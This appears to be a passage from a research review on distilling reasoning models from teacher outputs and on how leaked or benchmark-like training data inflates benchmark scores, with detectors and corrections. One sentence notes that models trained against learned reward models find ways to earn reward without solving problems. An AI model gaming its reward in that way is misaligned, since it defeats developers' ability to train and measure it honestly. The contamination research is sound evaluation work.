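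The LIMA team took this as support for what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that tuning teaches a model little more than which format to use with people. The Berkeley team had explained its own results in essentially the same way. The LIMA evidence has the same weakness as the Berkeley ratings, since it consists almost entirely of judgements about open-ended answers. It shows that 1,000 examples can satisfy raters, but not that other data would fail to add ability, because the team didn't run tests that would clearly reveal added ability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a similar objection. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis is stated without defining "knowledge" or "capabilities". Its supporters have therefore relied on quite different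 kinds of evidence, such as how few examples a model needs or how few of its parameters have to change.

The hypothesis has better support for facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) varied how many of the fine-tuning questions had answers that the model didn't already know. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it also gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. This is close to what Schulman had predicted. But imitation turned out to work much better for maths, where a model can know every fact it needs and still fail to solve a problem.

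### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and six smaller models trained on its outputs. R1's weights are open, so anyone can download it and collect its full reasoning, whereas the Berkeley team imitated ChatGPT, which was proprietary. The six smaller models are therefore good evidence of what imitation can do, but weaker evidence of what an outsider can copy from a company that hides its model's reasoning.

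*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the teacher. The company trained a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on maths, coding and logic problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer in the right format and put no other conditions on the reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Further training made the reasoning more readable and produced R1, which scored 79.8%.

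DeepSeek then generated about 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these models, so it trained them with the same basic method that the Berkeley team had used.

To test whether the teacher was necessary, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of one of the students, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table compares the resulting model with that student. The starting scores come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, so the shares are approximate.

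| Benchmark | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After distillation | R1 | Share of gap closed by reinforcement learning | Share closed by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 38% | 86% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.0 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 57% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 27% | 58% |

Broad imitation in 2023 usually closed less than a third of the gap on benchmarks, and sometimes widened it. Style can't explain the new AIME scores, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a wrong number gets no credit, however confident the tone.

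The comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning isn't entirely fair. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning could learn only from its own attempts, while the distilled model learned from a model about twenty times larger that had already been through reinforcement learning. The table doesn't include the compute used for that earlier training. Distillation takes a developer little compute when someone else has already trained the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

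A student could also score higher just by more reliably finding solutions that its base model could already find occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt. With enough attempts, often a hundred or more, the base models caught up and overtook them, because the training had mostly made solutions that the base models could already find more likely.

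With distillation, by contrast, R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student stayed well above its base model however many attempts each had. This is the best evidence that imitation can add ability as well as make existing ability easier to use. The result doesn't show whether the student picked up R1's methods of reasoning or simply learned more mathematics from a very large set of worked problems.

### A thousand traces from a proprietary model

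Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, used far less data and a proprietary teacher. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental answer them. At the time, Google's service returned the model's reasoning along with its answer. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest that covered many subjects and tended to have long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

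The student model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Its teacher, Gemini, scored 60.0%, so the student closed 70% of the gap. That share is imprecise because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The student went from 8 correct answers to 15, and Gemini got 18, so one more correct answer from the student would have raised the share to 80%.

The choice of examples seemed to matter. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7% on AIME, while the chosen 1,000 did about as well as the whole pool of 59,000, which gave 53.3%. The choice made much less difference on MATH-500. The random set raised the score from 84.0 to 90.6 and the chosen set raised it to 93.0, so most of the gain came from training on almost any 1,000 traces.

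An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, but even the incorrect ones may have helped. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. They suspect that the base model had already learned to reason from pre-training text and that the traces only activated this ability, much as LIMA's hypothesis would suggest. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment.

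Activation is a reasonable explanation here, since a model can't learn much new mathematics from 1,000 problems. The training also gave the model some practice, because the pool included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. The student trained on R1's 800,000 examples scored higher still, at 72.6%, and the pass@k results suggest that some of what such students learned was new to them. So a few traces may bring out an ability the model already has, and many more may extend it.

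### Why traces carry more than answers

When a student copies a teacher's text y in reply to a question x, training minimises

**loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)**

where the sum runs over every token yₜ in the text. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, derive this loss from distillation in its original sense. Matching the teacher's probabilities exactly would mean adding up far too many possible replies, so one sampled reply takes their place.

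For a trivia question, the sum has only a few terms. On maths competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. In a sum over that reasoning, each term covers the student's prediction of one small step, given all the steps before it. With only a bare answer to learn from, the student has to predict the result directly from the question.

Gao's argument about experts who know things their imitators don't helps explain why this matters. If the teacher gives only the final number, the student has to guess the intermediate results of the calculation, whereas a trace includes them. A trace can't help in this way with a fact such as the capital of Tanzania, which can't be worked out in steps.

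The amount of text probably matters too. If R1's 800,000 examples averaged just 2,000 tokens, they would total 1.6 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as the largest Berkeley run used.

Learning to write at length also lets the student use more computation on each new problem. On the same 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%, while R1 solved 61.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues showed the effect within a single model. Adding the word "Wait" whenever their student was about to stop reasoning made it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% before the gains levelled off. The Berkeley team could treat ChatGPT's lists and summaries as style because they didn't make answers more accurate. In reasoning traces, writing more is still partly a matter of style, but it also helps the model get more answers right.

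Three other conditions helped.

The first is a capable base model. Students trained on the same data from R1 scored very differently on AIME 2024. The Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, so what a base model has learned matters as well as its size. These results support the Berkeley team's advice about base models.

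A narrow domain helps because practice in one subject does not necessarily improve another. The smallest Qwen student beat GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9 to 9.3, but lost on GPQA Diamond, 33.8 to 49.9, and on LiveCodeBench, 16.9 to 32.9. The teacher, R1, was also uneven when compared with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model and no long reasoning. R1 scored twice as high on AIME, but only five points higher on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and four points lower on the Chinese version.

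Checkable answers mattered most for training the teacher model. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct answers because a model trained against a learned reward model tends to find ways to earn reward without solving the problem. Relying on fixed rules also limits which abilities a developer can train this way, since nobody has a simple rule for grading an essay. Checking the teacher's answers before the student model copies them seems to matter much less.

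### The strongest teacher was not the best one

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this and many other choices in more than 1,000 experiments. They typically fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks. Because they changed one step of the recipe at a time, their results are among the best-controlled on imitation.

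In one set of experiments they changed only the teacher:

| Teacher | Student's average after maths data | Student's average after code data |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 42.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 29.0 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, produced better students than R1 did, even though R1 scores higher on several of the same benchmarks. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, R1 led QwQ by 23 points. The differences between the students are small but several times the standard error, so they are probably real. Guha and colleagues don't establish the cause. QwQ and the students all belong to the Qwen family, so QwQ's way of writing may have been easier for them to learn.

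Removing wrong answers didn't help. For maths, keeping only the answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, while keeping the same number at random gave 41.6. A solution that goes wrong near the end can still contain many good steps. Asking the teacher model the same question up to 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions. For code, drawing questions from the two best sources gave a score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 from sixteen sources. The Berkeley team and Wang and colleagues had both expected variety to matter a lot for a general assistant. It seems to matter less for a reasoning model tested on maths, code and science.

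The team then used the best recipe to make 1.2 million examples, called OpenThoughts3, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. On benchmarks kept aside until the end, the model's score rose from 8.0 to 53.3 on AIME 2025 and from 2.0 to 42.7 on a Harvard–MIT maths competition. But it fell from 12.7 to 10.2 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. Guessing could account for much of both scores on that test, so it can't rule out a small gain. Still, the large improvement in competition maths didn't carry over to expert questions in general.

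Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found a similar pattern in pre-training. They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, both to predict each next token and to match a teacher's probabilities for it, and repeated this with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on the most text, one the same size as the student improved its average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while one nearly five times larger improved it by only 2.8%. A teacher that was smaller than the student and trained less still improved it by 1.3%.

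These effects are small. The student's accuracy was about 40%, so a relative gain of 4.3% is less than two percentage points. The team also tried six ways of balancing the teacher's signal against the real text and reported the best result for each kind of test, which makes small gains look larger. The results are reasonable evidence that a stronger teacher can stop helping, but weak evidence about exactly which teacher is best.

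One explanation is that a student model can't follow everything a strong teacher writes. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and having them finish it four times from each point. Averaged over 1,000 solutions, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters finished correctly 71.0%, 85.5% and 91.9% of the time, respectively. On the harder half of the solutions, the smallest model finished correctly 48.0% of the time and the largest 84.8%.

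A correct solution is therefore more useful to some students than to others. But larger models can also solve more problems from scratch, so finishing a solution doesn't prove that a model used the teacher's steps. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained each student to match the token probabilities of the next larger model. The 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points on a set of olympiad problems, the 4-billion one gained nothing, and the 8-billion one lost a point. The maths training data came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems from which the larger students may have had little left to learn.

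### Signs of shallow copying

A student model can score higher without reasoning as its teacher does. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, R1's six students, and six instruction-tuned models for comparison. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to a man who tried to copy the walk of people in the city of Handan, failed, and forgot his own walk. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher.

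The team gave the models arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems that people had solved in earlier experiments. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the length of its reasoning and the time people took on the same problem. The correlation averaged 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the comparison models and 0.34 for the students. But the students were more accurate than the comparison models (90.0% versus 85.7%).

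Hu and colleagues conclude that the student models copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when to reason longer. They also report that distillation multiplies the length of a model's output by about 2.44 regardless of how hard the problem is, which they call the "Linear Inflation Law".

Those two findings can both be true only if the lengths of individual answers changed by quite different factors. The correlation uses the logarithm of length, and multiplying every length by 2.44 would have added the same amount to every logarithm, leaving the students' correlation at 0.53. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing averages, specifically the number of tokens each model used per correct answer, so it need not apply to each problem.

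The team also compared the students with models other than the ones they had started from before distillation. The 7-billion-parameter student, for instance, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the team compared it with a version that Alibaba had instruction-tuned. Some of the difference between 0.53 and 0.34 may come from that extra tuning.

A correlation with human reaction times shows whether a model writes more on problems that take people longer, but not whether it solves them. In this study, accuracy and correlation moved in opposite directions. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a language model, and a small student model should ideally write more on the problems that are hard for it. The measure is more informative about efficiency, since a model that writes thousands of tokens on easy problems wastes its user's money.

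The students' pattern of effort across problems had a correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for the comparison models. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but there is no sign of the closer match that would be expected if imitating R1 had taught the students when to think longer.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, tested how well students copy a teacher's general behaviour when they see only its text. Training raised the similarity in meaning between a Qwen student's answers and its teacher's from 0.788 to 0.862. A Llama model, used as a judge, picked out the teacher's answer from each pair about 66% of the time before training and 58% after, where guessing would give 50%. The remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, in technical subjects, and when Hasan altered the wording of a request. This suggests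 that even style doesn't always transfer completely. However, the test measures resemblance, so some of the differences could be places where the student is better.

### Training on the student's own outputs

Copying fixed text has another weakness, which grows with the length of the text. During training, the student predicts each token of the teacher's solution from the teacher's preceding text. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If a student makes an error it can't recover from in 1% of its steps, it will get through a 10-step solution 90% of the time, but a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. Traces in which the teacher notices and corrects an error may reduce the problem, but they contain the teacher's errors rather than the student's.

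On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for each next token in the student's text, and training minimises

**loss = Σ KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)**

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the sum runs over the positions in the student's text. The student therefore gets feedback in the situations that it actually reaches. According to Yan and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma models have used this method.

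This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often hide, and is hard to apply when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues, at Alibaba Cloud, used a version that needs only the teacher's text. They had the student start a solution, cut it off at a random point and had the teacher finish it, then trained the student on the teacher's part. This was the last and smallest stage of a recipe with 448,000 examples, and they report that it improved scores further and made answers shorter.

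Their student had only 4 billion parameters, and their teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The student scored 88.5 on AIME 2024 and 83.3 on AIME 2025, so a very small model had passed R1's score of 79.8 on the 2024 competition within about a year. Alibaba had already put the student's base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, through extensive post-training, so we can't tell from the score how much the new teacher added.

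Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, applied the idea at an earlier stage, when developers continue pre-training a base model on text from one subject. They trained two base models on the same billion tokens of mathematical web text in the usual way. Llama-3.2-3B improved on two maths benchmarks, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base got substantially worse. They then had the Qwen model write its own continuations from points in that text, with feedback from a teacher, and it scored higher than it had at the start. They suspect that copying text of mixed quality does more harm to a model that already reasons well. This remains a guess because they tested only two base models, but LLaMA's lower scores after training on ShareGPT show that fixed text can do damage in other settings too.

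### Whether the 2023 claim survives

These experiments refute the claim that imitation passes on a teacher's style but little of its ability. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs closed 58% to 86% of the gap to R1 on tests that give no credit for style. This is not limited to open-weight teachers, since training on 1,000 traces from a proprietary Gemini model closed most of the gap on AIME. The Berkeley team's statement in 2024 that more imitation data alone could not bridge the gap was also too strong, at least for maths and code.

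The Berkeley study also found, more narrowly, that ordinary chat data does little for tasks it doesn't cover, while data aimed at a task can help a lot. That finding has held up better. Most reasoning data is aimed at particular tasks. It covers far more than the study's trivia questions, but it still consists mainly of problems a model can work out step by step. No experiment described here shows a student matching its teacher on everything people ask for, and Gekhman and colleagues give good reason to expect that rare facts will remain difficult.

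It is harder to tell how much of the improvement since 2023 came from better data and how much from better base models. Orca outperformed Vicuna with the same base model, which suggests that data matters a lot. Scores varied widely among the models trained on R1's traces, which suggests that the base model also matters a lot. None of these teams ran a direct test, which would train LLaMA-13B on R1's traces and Qwen2.5-32B on the 2023 ShareGPT conversations, then compare the two on the same benchmarks.

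The Berkeley team's commercial advice needs the biggest correction. They thought a company with a much stronger base model had little to fear from imitation. The risk now depends on how close a rival's base model already is, and on whether the company lets customers see its model's reasoning. Experiments that train small models on the outputs of openly available ones can't settle the separate dispute over how much such copying explains the standing of Chinese models.

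## Experiments that put test questions into the training data

A released model's benchmark score doesn't show how the model would have done without leaked questions. Researchers can measure the difference by training two models in the same way but adding test questions to the data of only one. If nothing else differs, the gap between their scores is the inflation caused by those questions.

### How much planted questions add

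*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment with MATH, a set of competition problems. The team pre-trained models of several sizes on text that contained different numbers of copies of the test set. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size.

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter models called Hubble. Both were trained in the same way on 500 billion tokens, except that one model's text also contained questions from five benchmarks, with each question repeated up to 256 times. The team compared the models' scores on many 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions were planted ones. On MMLU, questions planted once distorted the score by about 2 points, questions planted 16 times by 6 points, and questions planted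 64 or 256 times by 13 points. Because only 30% of each test was planted, a 13-point rise overall means a rise of roughly 44 points on the planted questions.

The effect also depended on the benchmark. The heaviest planting distorted scores by 24 points on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, but by only 5 on WinoGrande, whose questions have two options. A model that doesn't know the answer to a WinoGrande question still has an even chance of guessing it, so a leak can't raise its score as much.

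In 2023, Yang and colleagues put reworded test questions into training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites their work as evidence that fairly small amounts of either exact or reworded test questions can inflate scores.

### Leakage and better training can give the same score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, added benchmark questions to fine-tuning data. They compared three training sets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One had 15,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset built by Guha and colleagues. Another had 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks, with worked solutions from QwQ-32B. The largest was the full OpenThoughts3 set of 1.2 million examples. The team had filtered its own clean data to remove examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks. In the table,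 the last two GPQA scores were calculated from the averages.

| Benchmark | 15,000 clean examples | 10,000 clean examples plus the benchmarks | 1.2 million clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
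| **Average** | **42.5** | **53.3** | **61.2** |

Adding the benchmarks to the training data raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half of the 18.7 points gained from using 80 times as much clean data. If a 7-billion-parameter model averages 53.3, readers can't tell from the average whether its developer trained it on the test or on a few hundred thousand good examples. Even a higher score isn't a sign of cheating, since the model with the highest average in the table was trained on clean data.

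The model trained on the benchmarks beat the 1.2-million-example model on GPQA and Minerva Math but scored at least 20 points lower on both AIME tests. This odd pattern in the separate scores might make an outsider suspicious, but a developer could produce a similar one just by collecting more science examples.

One of the two smaller training sets has 5,000 more clean examples than the other. Wang and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using the same 10,000 clean examples in both sets and adding half of each benchmark's questions to one. The untuned model averaged about 27. Training on the clean set raised the average to 38.4, and training on the set with benchmark questions raised it to 47.2, so the leak added nearly nine points. The team also trained three of the smaller models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, again including benchmark questions in the data, and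 their averages rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points.

Models don't seem to simply recall the answers from leaked worked solutions. The model in the table's middle column was trained on a solution to every AIME 2025 problem about 15 times (three copies over five passes through the data), but it solved only 40% of the problems. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, and a model that writes its own version can make a mistake at any step. The model may have learned from the leaked solutions partly as it would from any other worked examples, which would make it harder to separate the effect of leakage from that of ordinary training.

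### Practice that resembles the test

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues compared "benchmaxxing", their term for training on synthetic data closely related to a benchmark, with training on the test set itself. They used models of several sizes and presented the work, *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026.

To measure the effect, they also tested each model on a held-out set that calls for the same abilities as the benchmark. Their Inflation Score is how much the extra data widened the gap between the two tests:

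**Inflation Score = (benchmark − held-out, with the extra data) − (benchmark − held-out, without it)**

Suppose a model scores 40 on the benchmark and 38 on the held-out set. A matching model that also trains on benchmark-like data scores 60 and 45. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 13. The benchmark score rose by 20 points, but the held-out score rose by only 7. If the held-out score had also risen by 20, to 58, the Inflation Score would be zero.

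Subtracting the original gap accounts for the possibility that one test was harder to begin with. That gap is missing for the Olmo model's drop from IFEval to IFBench. Calculating an Inflation Score would require a matching model without the IFEval-style training.

The measure's accuracy depends on the held-out set. If the held-out questions use an unfamiliar answer format, a model can improve at the underlying task without its score on them fully reflecting the gain, and the formula will overstate inflation. It will understate inflation if the held-out questions are so similar to the benchmark's that the same shortcuts work on both.

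Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on data similar to a benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test set. A dataset can therefore pass every check for copied questions and still distort scores just as badly. This is a particular problem for imitation, because an easy way to make training data is to ask a teacher model for more questions like a benchmark's. The Berkeley team made their Natural Questions data this way but had no matched set of other trivia questions to measure how much of the gain carried over.

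The team also rewrote the school maths benchmark GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. For instance, a problem about sharing apples among children might become one about dividing bolts among machines. Someone who can do the sums should be able to solve both versions. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on the rewrite, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to GSM8K's usual wording. A rewrite can also make problems harder for all models, so the drop is evidence of shortcuts only to the extent that it exceeds the drop in models without such training.

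Finding this kind of data before training is difficult. Standard filters look for copied text, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find questions on similar topics. Thankaraj and colleagues compared gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change each of the model's parameters. If a training example and a benchmark question have similar gradients, training on either changes the model in much the same way, even when the texts look different. Comparing gradients detected specialization better than comparing embeddings did, though imperfectly. It also can't show whether the material is objectionable, since a good maths textbook should change a model in ways that help with maths tests.

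The team then audited 46 open-weight models and found similar patterns, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to laboratory models. The audit is weaker evidence than the experiments because the team didn't control the models' training data, and other differences in that data could have produced some of the patterns.

### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. This includes adding instruction data to pre-training, rewriting web text as questions and answers, or choosing a data mixture because it improves benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading when some developers do more of it than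 others.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, dividing them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The team fitted this equation to the scores:

**accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise**

C is the computation used in pre-training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

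The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. Afterwards the newer models led by half a point on each benchmark, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, with some rising from chance accuracy to well above it.

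To test this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to some of the older models and compared them with the other older models. The practice created an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the one the researchers were trying to explain. The advantage disappeared when all of the models got the same practice.

The newer models might also have memorized leaked MMLU questions, so the team tested this with two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models pulled ahead by about as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorization can't easily explain why the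 advantage appeared in only one. The newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 maths examples can teach a model mathematics as well as make it familiar with a test. The newer models may really have been better at maths because their pre-training data contained more of it, and fine-tuning may have given the older models the maths training they had lacked. If so, the adjustment shows where the newer models' advantage came from, but not that the advantage was false. The same difficulty applies to Hassid and colleagues' networks, which were trained only on worked problems.

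Fine-tuning each model on practice questions takes less compute than pre-training, but outsiders often can't do it with proprietary models. The remedy also isn't designed to correct for leaked test questions. If one model has memorized the actual test questions, practice on different ones won't teach the other models those answers.

### When rankings survive inflated scores

Benchmarks have guided the field for decades despite these faults. Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the equal-practice study, has written a book about benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

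Benchmarks may still be useful because many decisions depend only on how models rank. A company choosing between two models needs to know which is better, but not whether that model deserves 80 or 70. If every developer trains its models for a test about equally, the scores all rise but the order can stay the same.

Comparing models by their scores is misleading when some have practiced more for the test than others. A 19-point advantage on GSM8K is enough to put many newer models ahead of older ones that would match them after the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found model families that looked clearly superior only until all the models were given the same practice. Pre-training computation then predicted scores more closely, explaining 99% of the variation on MMLU, up from 94%, and 96% on GSM8K, up from 90%.

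The adjusted ranking is useful to someone choosing a base model to fine-tune. Someone who plans to use a model as released may care more about the original ranking, because the released model includes whatever preparation its developer did.

Leaks can also change a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four released base models, some of which could write out test questions without being shown them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average, 85.2, but fell to last place with 68.6 when leaked questions earned no credit. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model could have answered some of those questions without the leak. By the study's figures, ERNIE would still have come first if each model had deserved at least two thirds of the points it lost. The detected leaks therefore put its first place in doubt but don't establish its correct rank.

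### What detectors and rewritten tests can do

A detector scores each question by how likely the model is to have trained on it. Researchers who planted some of the questions themselves can check how often a planted question scores higher than an unplanted one. With random scores, this would happen 50% of the time.

Wei and colleagues found that four simple detectors scored 53% to 56% on MMLU questions that appeared only once in the Hubble model's training data, and more than 99% on questions that appeared at least 64 times. Missing the light contamination does limited harm, since that contamination changed the overall score by only about two points.

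Reasoning models are more worrying because their scores can be heavily inflated without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on reasoning models trained on planted questions and worked solutions, including the R1 students whose scores had risen by up to 12 points. Most detectors did little better than guessing, and one that had previously been among the best averaged 59%. Detectors typically rely on a model being more confident about questions it has seen, but training raised these models' confidence about as much on similar questions that the team had held back. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model's scores are clean.

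Another approach is to change the test. Writing a new one is expensive, so researchers often rewrite existing questions instead. GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, according to *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sun's team tested 20 ways of rewriting questions, including replacing words with synonyms, translating questions, shuffling the options and having a model write new questions based on the old ones. They contaminated ten models by fine-tuning each one on each of five benchmarks.

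They judged each method by two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original test. An unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but can have poor resistance. Replacing a maths test with a history test might give high resistance but would lower fidelity, because the test would no longer measure maths.

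Earlier studies had mostly compared overall accuracy, which can hide large changes in the questions a model gets right. If a model correctly answers only questions 1 and 2 on the original test and only questions 4 and 5 on the rewritten one, its accuracy is the same, but the two tests may be measuring different things.

None of the 20 methods was significantly more resistant than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks, and none combined strong fidelity with strong resistance. Some may still help on particular tests. Sun and colleagues used three detectors to choose models that were clean at the start, but detectors can miss light contamination. One benchmark, RepliQA, avoids this problem because it was new and asks about invented people and places.

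These results also mean that a model that does well on a rewritten test such as Factory-GSM may still be benefiting from having seen the original. Rewriting a test is therefore better at exposing some kinds of inflation than at proving that a score is not inflated.

### Correcting a score with planted questions

Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" the training data by adding some test questions, at random and in known numbers, and then use these questions to correct the final score. The developer knows which of them the model saw and how often, and can therefore use them to convert a detector's raw scores into probabilities.

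The team's best all-round method also uses a second language model to estimate how hard each question is. The two estimates combine as follows:

**corrected result = P(leaked) × P(correct without the leak) + (1 − P(leaked)) × actual result**

Suppose the tested model answers a question correctly, so its actual result is 1. The detector's estimate is an 80% chance that the question leaked, and the second model's answers suggest a 40% chance that the tested model would have answered correctly without the leak. The corrected result is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.52. Averaging these corrected results over all the questions gives the corrected score.

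Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble pair, where the clean model's score shows what the answer should be. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points:

| Which questions leaked | No correction | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
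| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The method works very well when leaks are heavy and random. When only easy questions leak, it badly distorts the score by removing credit the model would have earned anyway. When hard questions leak, it removes about half of the error. A developer would need some idea of which situation applies before trusting the corrected score.

The detector needed only about ten planted questions to work properly, and planting Wikipedia passages instead often worked nearly as well. Estimating whether the model would have answered correctly took several hundred questions. Without this estimate, giving less weight to suspicious questions still cut the error from 13.1 points to 6.4 under heavy random leaks.

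All of the planted questions were exact copies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction handles reworded ones. If training on leaked questions helps a model answer similar questions it hasn't seen, Wei and colleagues count the improvement as real learning and deliberately don't correct for it. Their correction therefore targets leaked questions rather than benchmark-adjacent practice, which Thankaraj and colleagues found can inflate a score just as much.

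The method also requires the developer to plant the questions before training, and others can check the result only if the developer discloses them.

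## New test questions and searches for leaks in released models

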